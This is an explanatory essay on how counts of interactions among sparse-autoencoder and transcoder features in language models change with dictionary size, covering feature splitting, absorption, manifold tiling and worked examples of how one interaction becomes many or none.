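# How interaction counts among dictionary features change with dictionary size and feature splitting

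## What are dictionary features, and what counts as an interaction between them?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by working out what its parts do. Individual neurons are often poor units for this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions that a second, much simpler network learns from the first network's internal activations. They call a set of these features a dictionary. Whoever trains the dictionary chooses its size, which might be five hundred features or thirty million. This makes it hard to determine how many of a network's features interact, because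 the count may reflect only the size of the dictionary rather than the network itself.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the activations, written here as a vector x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates x by a weighted sum of fixed directions in which almost all the weights are zero. Its encoder turns x into one non-negative number per feature:

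f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a learned matrix, b a learned vector, and σ a function that sets negative values to zero (in some versions it also zeroes everything except the largest few). The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those numbers:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation on the token, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

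L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the other term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens. λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of penalty, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, do not specify the penalty's exact form, since newer SAEs vary it.

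The number of features m is the dictionary size, or width, and the trainer fixes it before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. A feature is active on a token when fᵢ(x) is above zero, and L0 is the average number of active features per token. L0 can be far smaller than m. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with only about a hundred active at any one token position.

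A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the network's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that contain the neurons) from that block's input. It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point in the network.

### Connections, co-firing and joint effects

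Researchers use the word "interaction" for several different things, and a count of one says little about the others.

Sometimes "interaction" means a connection through the weights. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) take the dot product of the decoder direction of a feature in an earlier transcoder and the encoder vector of a feature in a later one. The result depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activation gives that feature's direct contribution to the later feature on a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues build their diagrams of a model's computation from the same kind of product and write of "direct feature-feature interactions". Because they designed their setup to make these contributions additive, "connection" is a better name than "interaction".

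Two features co-fire when they are active on the same token. Features for "legal text" and "Latin phrase" may constantly fire together yet have separate effects, and very common features fire alongside nearly everything. To separate real coupling from this background, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a statistical model with one term for how often each feature fires and another for each pair, so that a feature's frequency alone does not make it look coupled to all the others. This model still describes only when features fire, so it does not show what they do once active.

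In the remaining case, two features together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of features to the decoder. One learned product, between a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature, corresponds to contexts about Starbucks. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits an attention score, which governs how strongly one token position draws on another, into terms that each multiply a feature at one position by a feature at the other. Removing either feature removes the whole term, so the two have a joint effect on the attention score, though not necessarily on the model's output.

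From here on, "interaction" means only this non-additive part of a joint effect.

### Measuring an interaction

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure it by deletion. For a given prompt they pick the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They then remove some of the 16 by subtracting the contributions fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activations, and keep the rest. Everything else in x stays as it was, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers read one number off the result. Call that number g. For two features, the interaction is

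g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

Suppose g is the log-odds that the model gives to a particular next word, and four runs produce these invented values: 1.0 with neither feature, 1.5 with only the first, 2.0 with only the second, and 4.0 with both. Alone, the first feature adds 0.5 and the second adds 1.0. If their effects simply added, both together would give 2.5. They give 4.0, so the interaction is 4.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.5. If the last run had given 2.5, the interaction would be zero even though both features affect g. If it had given 2.0, the interaction would be −0.5, as one would expect when two features partly do the same job.

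The measured interaction depends on the scale of g. In the additive case, the log-odds were 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and the formula gave 0. Converting them to plain odds gives roughly 2.7, 4.5, 7.4 and 12.2, and the same formula now gives about 3.0, even though the network has not changed. A report of an interaction therefore has to state which output was read and in what units.

The decoder rebuilds x by summing features, so interactions come from the later layers, which, as Ma and colleagues point out, are not linear. If g were a linear function of x plus a constant, every interaction would vanish. A single later neuron can produce an interaction between two features in the same layer that have no connection to each other. Suppose the neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, and each feature supplies an input of exactly 1. Either feature alone produces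 0 and both together produce 1, so the interaction is 1.

The definition extends to larger groups. For a set B of r features, with S standing for whichever other features remain in place, the interaction of order r is

I(B) = Σ (−1)^(r−|C|) g(C ∪ S), summed over every subset C of B

where |C| is the number of features in C. For r = 2 this is the four-term formula above. For r = 3 it has eight terms, and there is an easier way to think of it: the order-three interaction is the change in a pair's interaction when a third feature comes in. If the pair above has an interaction of 1.5 with some third feature present and 0.5 with it deleted, the triple has an interaction of 1.0.

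A pair's interaction value therefore depends on which other features are present, even on one prompt, so Ma and colleagues average over random choices of which other features to keep. This is reasonable, but a pair that scores +1 with half of those choices and −1 with the other half averages to zero. The computation needed to measure interactions also grows quickly with their order. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, 560 triples and 65,536 subsets in all, and Ma and colleagues sampled 384 subsets per prompt.

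### Which pairs go into the count

A dictionary of m features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. A dictionary of 512 features has 130,816 possible pairs, one of 4,096 has about 8.4 million, one of 16,384 has about 134 million, and one of thirty million has about 450 trillion. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) worry about this growth for connections between features. They were training dictionaries of tens of millions of features and thought that billions might eventually be necessary.

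Active pairs are pairs of features that fire together on a given token. If k features are active, there are k(k − 1)/2 such pairs, regardless of the dictionary size m. A short derivation in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows this, though it counts each pair twice, once in each order. A hundred active features make 4,950 active pairs, whether the dictionary holds ten thousand features or ten million. The average number of active pairs depends on how the number of active features varies across tokens, as well as on L0. If half of all tokens have 50 active features and the other half have 150, L0 is still 100, but the average number of active pairs is 6,200.

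Deleting a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so only pairs of features that are both active on a token can interact there in Ma and colleagues' sense. In steering, by contrast, a researcher adds feature directions to the activations by hand, and can combine two features that no ordinary text would activate at once.

The non-negligible pairs are those whose interaction is larger than a stated threshold. Most people mean this count when they ask how many interactions a network has, but it is the hardest of the three to define. Without a threshold, nearly every active pair qualifies, because the four terms hardly ever cancel exactly in a non-linear network. The count therefore needs a threshold, but the data may not indicate where to set it.

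*Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) lists every connection among the tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, about 331 million connections in all, and estimates how much each one affects the model's predictions. Among the connections that leave one particular token, the effects spanned ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't. When the weakest connections were deleted first, keeping 55% of the total raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by about 0.0001 nats, keeping 30% raised it by 0.01, and keeping 15% raised it by 0.07. The number of connections that matter could therefore be 182 million, 99 million or 50 million, depending on the threshold. I see no reason to expect counts of interactions to depend less on the threshold.

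The interaction count depends on the choice of text as much as on the threshold. Turner and colleagues recall that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features involved never fired together. In their tiny model, the largest connection from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Computer code will activate different pairs of features from news stories, and a longer sample will include active pairs that a shorter one missed. If a dictionary of 16,384 features had 100 active per token and its activity were spread evenly, any given pair would fire together about once in 27,000 tokens.

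Even deciding whether a feature is active can require a threshold. Some SAEs keep only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) fixed a separate firing threshold for each feature, calibrated on 5 million tokens, before counting co-firing.

### Feature splitting

An interaction count depends on dictionary size as well as on the threshold and the body of text, because the features themselves change as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues noticed this in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer. Their standard example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096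 had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to ASCII text. Together, the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the original feature. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features.

In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary, the parent, is replaced by several narrower ones, its children, in a larger dictionary. The split is not always clean, and Bricken and colleagues also saw features merge from one dictionary size to the next. Splitting can change the number of interactions we count. If the single base64 feature interacts with some other feature, we would count one pair in the small dictionary but might count three in the larger one, for the same network and the same text.

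### Why anyone counts

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from AI safety. Cunningham and colleagues describe an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that it will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. Olah (2023) describes a looser version of this hope in *Interpretability Dreams*. Tests can only sample a model's behaviour, but a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over" and so a way to make claims about all of that behaviour. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

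The plan works best if the effects of features add. An inspector could then examine each feature once and work out the effect of any combination by addition, including combinations in which many small contributions add up to something harmful. But if features interact, two that each look harmless may together produce behaviour that neither produces alone, and inspecting single features would not reveal it. A dictionary of 30 million features has 450 trillion pairs and more than 10²¹ triples, which is too many to check. The plan can therefore work only if nearly all of these combinations have negligible interactions, and if the number that remain does not keep growing as dictionaries get larger.

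## Why do features split, and does the splitting ever stop?

A larger dictionary can differ from a smaller one in four ways. It may add a feature for something the smaller dictionary missed. It may replace a broad feature with several narrow ones (splitting), or merge two independent properties into one feature (composition). It may also keep a broad feature that no longer fires on cases covered by a narrower one (absorption). The first change lowers the training loss by reducing the reconstruction error. The other three can lower the loss without improving the reconstruction, because they reduce total feature activity, and with it the sparsity penalty. So a finer feature may be something the network uses, or it may only be a sparser way to represent what the smaller dictionary already contained.

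### What the sparsity penalty does

Suppose each activation on mathematical text is the sum of a "maths" direction and a direction for the branch, either "geometry" or "topology", and that all three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with a single maths feature can capture only what the two kinds of text share. A dictionary with three features could represent each direction separately. Two features would then fire on every token at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. Two features can also reconstruct the tokens exactly if one points along "maths plus geometry" and the other along "maths plus topology". Only one of them then fires on each token, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This makes the penalty on total activity almost 30% lower, but the dictionary no longer has a broad maths feature.

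Composition saves the same amount but takes more dictionary entries, because independent properties can combine in many ways. Three colours and three shapes, for example, need six entries if represented separately but nine if each coloured shape has its own. Only a large dictionary may have enough spare entries for this.

Absorption needs a hierarchy, in which a narrow property never occurs without a broad one. The word "short" always starts with S, for example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption then lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction perfect. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", again at right angles and of length one, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The "short" feature gets the decoder direction v + δu, and the encoder of the "starts with S" feature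 changes so that it fires at only 1 − δ on the word "short". The dictionary then rebuilds that word as

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

which is correct for every δ. The total activity on the word is 2 − δ, so training can keep lowering the loss until δ reaches 1 and the "starts with S" feature is silent on "short". The proof lets the decoder directions grow longer. Many SAEs hold them at length one, in which case the activity falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, but absorption still pays.

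To see whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known features and trained a four-feature dictionary on them. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The dictionary's version of feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and its version of feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features.

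The same thing happens in language models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, one feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A second feature fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles). But it fires about five times as strongly as the first feature would, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Deleting the second feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than deleting any other feature did. Deleting everything in it except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

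Absorption can also be partial. In a version of the toy data where feature 0 varied in strength, its dictionary feature still fired alongside feature 1, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the dictionary feature fired at 0.67. Partial absorption complicates pair counts because a parent that fires at 0.22 is still active and still forms a pair with its child.

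Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives average rates of up to about 0.35 across a broad range of dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues' measure probably understates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several narrow features absorb the broad one together. Training a larger dictionary therefore won't restore the broad feature's full coverage, at least with these methods.

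### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

Leask and colleagues tried to separate the new features in a larger dictionary from those that rework old ones. They trained eight dictionaries, of 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and developed a method they call stitching, in which they insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice.

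They could not test every combination of features this way, so they compared each decoder direction in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one and took the highest cosine similarity. They classed features below 0.7 as novel and those above 0.7 as "reconstruction" features, which represent information the smaller dictionary already captures. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of around 0.3. On tokens where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

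Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked features from the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each linked group from the smaller dictionary with its counterpart from the larger one. Adding the novel features lowered the error but raised L0, while swapping the linked groups lowered both on average. These steps took them from 768 features to 12,288. In some groups one feature split into two, as expected, but in others a single feature of the larger dictionary was similar to several features of the smaller one, which suggests composition.

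The threshold is a rule of thumb. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 after looking at the GPT-2 results, and used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. At the 0.7 threshold, a feature that merges two properties in equal parts, at right angles, only just counts as a reconstruction feature, because its cosine similarity with each is 0.707. A feature that merges three in the same way has a similarity of 0.577 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already held all three. Some of the 657 may be recombinations of this kind.

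To look for recombinations directly, researchers trained a "meta-dictionary" of 2,304 entries on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four entries on average and explained 55.47% of the variance of those directions. The feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, breaks down into entries for science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73% of 1,000 trials, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-dictionary's entries also resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each entry with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

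A good deal of the larger dictionary therefore consists of recombined parts. The other 44.5% of the variance could be detail that belongs only to the fine features, or further parts that 2,304 entries, used about four at a time, are too few to capture. Because somebody chose the meta-dictionary's size and sparsity limit, there is no more reason to treat its entries as the basic units than the features of any other small dictionary. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

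### Why a feature cannot fire only inside another

The absorption proof covers two features at right angles. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives a more general condition. A trained dictionary should be at an optimum, where no small change lowers the loss, and this restricts which features can coexist.

Take a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. Let both directions have length one, with an angle θ between them. Now make a small change. Reduce the activation of "dog" on each token by ε times the activation of "labrador", where ε is tiny, and make up for it by adding ε times the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction. The reconstruction is exactly the same as before. The "labrador" direction is now slightly too long, by a factor of about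 1 + ε cos θ, so shrink it back to length one and raise its activation by the same factor. The total activity on each labrador token has changed by

−ε(1 − cos θ) × (activation of "labrador")

This is negative unless the two directions are identical (cos θ = 1). When they differ, a small change lowers the loss, so the dictionary was not at an optimum.

The argument depends on "labrador" never firing alone. If it sometimes fires while "dog" is off, the change would push "dog" below zero on those tokens, and activations can't be negative. The only remedy within this kind of change is to raise "dog" by a constant amount on every token, which adds activity. The pair survives if the added activity is at least as large as the saving:

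1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of "labrador" while "dog" is off) ÷ (average activation of "labrador" over all tokens)

In a perfect hierarchy the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails at every angle. Two arrangements satisfy it. In splitting, "dog" disappears and each breed has its own feature. In absorption, "dog" remains but fires only on dogs that no breed feature covers. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the children is "any other dog".

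Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 features. About 3,700 of them fired on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens, giving roughly 14 million ordered pairs, none of which broke the condition. To check that a dictionary could fail the test, Dorrell applied the same layer-8 dictionary to activations from other layers and to other kinds of text. On layer-4 activations, 146 pairs broke the condition, and some pairs also broke it on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. On Python code, a feature that normally responds to islands and beaches fired only when a feature for stray spaces was also firing.

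The clean result on GPT-2's usual text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the condition is easy to meet. If "labrador" fires on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, then one token where it fires without "dog" makes the right-hand side 100, and the left-hand side can never exceed 2. A child feature could fire alongside its parent 999 times out of 1,000 and still meet the condition. Dorrell notes that a single such token may be enough. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that meets it may still be unstable in some other way. Chanin and colleagues' toy dictionary learned partial absorption even when the child occurred alone 5% of the time.

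All this concerns an idealised form of dictionary learning, in which each token's activations take whatever values minimise the loss and the penalty is on the sum of the activations. In an SAE, a simple encoder has to compute the activations, and many newer SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalising the sum.

### One feature for every ray

In this idealised setting, splitting goes on for a very long time. Suppose two features at right angles fire on a token with activations 3 and 4, for a total activity of 7. A single feature pointing along their sum could reconstruct the same vector with an activation of only 5. The same replacement reduces total activity whenever two features with different directions fire together, because the sum of two such vectors is shorter than their combined lengths. With an unlimited dictionary, the solution with the least total activity therefore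 uses at most one feature per token, pointing from the constant vector c directly at that token's activations.

Tokens that lie on the same ray from c can share a feature, and tokens within a distance λ of c need none, where λ is the weight on the penalty. The number of rays then determines how many features the best dictionary needs. This number can be small for simple data. When Dorrell gave a dictionary thirty features to describe points on a flat cross, only four ever fired, one for each arm. A language model's activations vary in hundreds of dimensions, and hardly any two tokens will lie on exactly the same ray, so the limit is close to one feature per training token. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens, about three thousand times the number of features in their largest dictionary. If a dictionary reached this limit, no two features would fire together, so there would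 be no active pairs to count.

Dorrell also gives a test for whether splitting has finished. Another feature can lower the loss only if some token's reconstruction error is larger than λ. For the GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 features, λ is about 2.3 on a typical token in Dorrell's units. The error along its largest direction has a standard deviation of about 3, so some tokens must have errors larger than λ, and adding features could still lower the loss.

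The test also suggests that a heavier penalty can stop splitting sooner, even though the penalty causes splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which compares the problem to measuring a coastline that gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, provides some experimental support. Small networks with 64 hidden neurons learned a toy task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, and the dictionaries ranged from half to sixteen times the number of neurons. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept rising at every size tested, and with a weight of 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Choosing the weight is much harder in a language model, where nobody knows the right number of features. A heavier penalty also makes a dictionary sparser, and sparser dictionaries have more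 absorption.

### When features lie on a curved surface

Networks may not represent everything as separate directions. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week around a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study how growing dictionaries represent such curved surfaces, which they call feature manifolds. They trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that adding features kept lowering the loss, with each feature covering a shorter arc. The loss could keep falling until dozens of features covered the circle. In a real dictionary, dozens of entries would then cover one thing the network represents.

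Their model treats training as a problem of dividing the dictionary's m entries among the network's many underlying features, numbered from most to least common. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ entries, and L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on that feature. The best dictionary makes the total p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + … as small as possible. If every underlying feature is a single direction, one entry captures it fully and a second is useless, so a larger dictionary uses its extra entries for rarer features.

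For surfaces, Michaud and colleagues assume that both quantities follow power laws:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and L(n) ∝ n^−β

A large α means that features quickly become rarer down the list. A small β means that the loss on a surface falls slowly, so another entry always reduces it a little more. If α < β, the number of underlying features represented grows in proportion to m. If β < α, it grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common surfaces keep absorbing entries that could have gone to rarer features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger represents only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single surface took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million entries represented only 3 million features.

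It is unclear whether real dictionaries meet the condition β < α, because neither number is known. Michaud and colleagues estimate α from how often the features of two Gemma dictionaries fire. When they ranked the features from most to least frequent, the frequency fell with rank to the power −0.57 in one dictionary and −0.74 in the other, and they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the power is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so neither dictionary would meet the condition. The estimate is unreliable either way, because splitting, absorption and tiling all change how often a dictionary's features fire. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

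The value of β depends on the shape of the surface. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.05, below all of their estimates of α. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the loss instead levelled off at about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They regard this as the more realistic case, because features in real networks fire with varying intensity, and as the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem.

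This result appears to conflict with Dorrell's limit. Points spread over every direction lie on infinitely many rays, whatever their distance from the centre, so the ideal dictionary should keep splitting. The encoder probably explains the discrepancy. An ordinary SAE feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and a threshold that picks out a narrow arc among weak activations will pick out a much wider one among strong activations. The encoder therefore can't isolate a single ray at every strength, as the ideal solution requires. If this is right, a trained SAE may stop splitting well before the theory predicts.

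The evidence from dictionaries is mixed. If many features tiled one surface, their directions would be nearly the same. Michaud and colleagues found few such cases in the Gemma dictionaries, and in one dictionary they examined closely, each feature with a close neighbour had one that never fired in 250 million tokens. In a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful share of features did have a close neighbour, though some of these may be duplicates.

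### Are the finer features the network's own?

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting as progress. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of true features, many of them close together, which a small dictionary summarizes and a larger one shows in more detail. Their base64 features offer some support. The feature that fires on digits gives much less weight to a digit as the next token than the feature that fires on letters does. This makes sense because the tokenizer would normally have merged two consecutive digits into one token. The split therefore matches a difference in what the network predicts, even though the dictionary was not trained to find that difference.

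Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also defend the idea of true features, but they don't equate them with the finest ones. They assume that a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" directions, some broad and some narrow. Under this assumption, they prove that a growing dictionary with the right sparsity recovers these atoms roughly from most to least common. A parent that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should therefore return alongside its children in a large one. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. For place names, biological species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes best recovered every level of the hierarchy, and some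 parents faded and then returned as the dictionaries grew.

The parent can return in Peng and colleagues' theory, even though Dorrell's condition rules out a parent and a child coexisting in a perfect hierarchy, because the two theories use different kinds of sparsity. Dorrell's penalty grows with all activity, so merging a parent into its child always lowers it. Peng and colleagues instead allow a fixed number of active features per input, with no penalty for using them. If that limit leaves room for both parent and child, merging them has no benefit. If it is too small, merging makes room for another feature and absorption becomes favourable again, which may be why Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs with a fixed limit. Peng and colleagues' result therefore depends on choosing the right limit, although their simulations suggest some leeway. It also tells us little about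 most of a large dictionary, since 70% of 4,096 features is about 2,870, or roughly 2% of a dictionary of 131,072.

The opposing view is that the penalty creates many of the fine features. The Einstein example fits this view, and so does a result in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. On one simple artificial distribution, a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two features, for penalty weights up to about 7. The random directions were clearly not the true features of that data. But with 1,000 of them, one presumably almost always points close to the right place, and activating it alone incurs little penalty.

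The existence of a fine feature is therefore weak evidence that the network treats it as a unit, since training would tend to produce the feature either way. Even the feature for base64 digits is ambiguous. Separate features for "base64" and "digit" might each affect the next-token prediction, and if the two effects simply added up, the combined feature would behave just as Bricken and colleagues observed. The combined feature is more likely to be a unit in the network if "base64" and "digit" together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. That difference is an interaction between the coarse features, and it can only be measured in a dictionary that still keeps them separate.

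## How does one interaction become many, or none, when features split?

Suppose two features, P and Q, fire together and have one interaction. A larger dictionary then replaces P with three children and Q with two. A researcher who counts again may find six interactions, 26, or none, depending on how the children fire and what effects they have, even though the network is the same. These counts are calculated from the definition of an interaction, and the effect sizes in the examples are invented.

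### When exactly one child fires

In an exclusive split, exactly one child is active whenever the parent would have been. Chanin and colleagues found what looks like an exclusive split in one of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. One feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", and together they cover the tokens that a single "starts with L" feature would. If the model only has to name a word's first letter, capitalization shouldn't matter, so each child should have the same effect as the single feature would.

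Suppose P and Q both split this way, and each child contributes the same vector to the activations as its parent did. On any one token, one child of P and one child of Q are active. Deleting them gives the same four values of g as deleting P and Q, so the interaction has the same size. But different children are active on different tokens, and in a large enough body of text all 3 × 2 = 6 combinations occur. The list of interacting pairs therefore grows from one entry to six, although there is still only one interaction on each token.

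The five children form ten possible pairs. The four pairs missing from the list are siblings, which never fire together and so can't interact.

The same reasoning covers larger groups. If the r features in an interaction have c₁, c₂, …, cᵣ children, one interaction becomes

c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵣ

interactions of the same order. When every feature in a dictionary splits into three, each pair becomes 9 pairs and each triple becomes 27 triples. The number of possible pairs also grows about ninefold, so the share of possible pairs that interact hardly changes.

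The product of the two features' child counts is an upper limit on the number of interactions, because some pairs of children may never fire together. Suppose P fires on the word "the", Q fires on technical writing, and both split by subject into mathematics, physics and biology. Each child of P will fire only alongside the child of Q for the same subject, so only three of the nine possible pairs occur in the text.

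Whether the count rises or falls can depend on which tokens the average includes. Say P and Q fire together on 6% of tokens, always with an interaction of 1.5. Averaged over the tokens where a pair is active, the interaction is 1.5 for the original pair and for each of the six new pairs. Averaged over all tokens, it is 0.09 for the original pair and, if the six new pairs are equally common, only 0.015 for each of them. With a threshold of 0.05, the count rises from one to six using the first average and falls from one to zero using the second.

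### When the children have different effects

Child features often differ in their effect on the model's predictions as well as in when they fire. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a version for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while a version for abstract algebra and topology makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

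When children differ like this, their interactions can differ too. The six pairs in the running example might have these values:

| | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 4 | 2 |
| P₂ | 1 | 0 |
| P₃ | 0 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, four of the six pairs count as interactions. Suppose the six combinations are equally common, and deleting a parent changes the output on each token exactly as deleting its active child would. The interaction between P and Q then averages 1. A researcher with only the small dictionary would see this average, but not that P₁ and Q₁ interact four times as strongly or that the interaction between P₃ and Q₂ has the opposite sign.

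Splitting can also reveal interactions that opposite signs had cancelled out. If three of the six pairs had a value of +2 and the other three −2, the interaction between P and Q would average zero, so the count would go from zero in the small dictionary to six in the large one.

In practice the parent's value won't be an exact average, because a parent has one direction while its children have several. Deleting P removes only what lies along its direction. The rest of what its children represent stays in the reconstruction error, which Ma and colleagues leave in place. Some of the interaction between children may therefore come from a part of the activations that deleting the parents doesn't remove.

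Whether the larger count carries information depends on how many numbers are needed to describe the six values. If the values are all equal, one number is enough, and the six interactions are copies. If each child only passes on its parent's interaction, scaled by its own strength, the value for Pᵢ and Qⱼ is aᵢbⱼ, and four numbers are enough. (There are five strengths, but doubling every a and halving every b leaves every product unchanged.) The values in the table fit neither pattern, so in that example the larger dictionary reveals something about the network.

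Some splits look less informative. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined dictionaries for GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some features that should have been binary had split into many smaller features with no clear interpretation. If two such features interact and each splits into ten pieces, up to 100 interactions could replace one. But an uninterpretable piece may still have its own effect, so a researcher would have to compare the interactions before dismissing them as copies.

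### When several children fire at once

Not all splits are exclusive. A feature for legal text might split into one for contracts and one for court rulings, and both would fire on a ruling about a contract. If each child supplied half of the parent's contribution and the later layers responded linearly, the two effects would add without interacting. But if either child alone is enough to produce the parent's full effect, the parent behaves as the OR of its children.

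Let xᵢ be 1 if child i is present and 0 if a researcher has deleted it. For a parent with three children,

x_P = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)

= x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

Each product is an AND, because it equals 1 only when all the features in it are present. The coefficients of the products are the interactions, measured with every other feature deleted. A parent with one effect and no interactions has split into three children with three effects and four interactions. The pairs have negative signs because the children's effects are redundant. In general, n children give 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so ten children give 1,023 terms, of which 1,013 are interactions.

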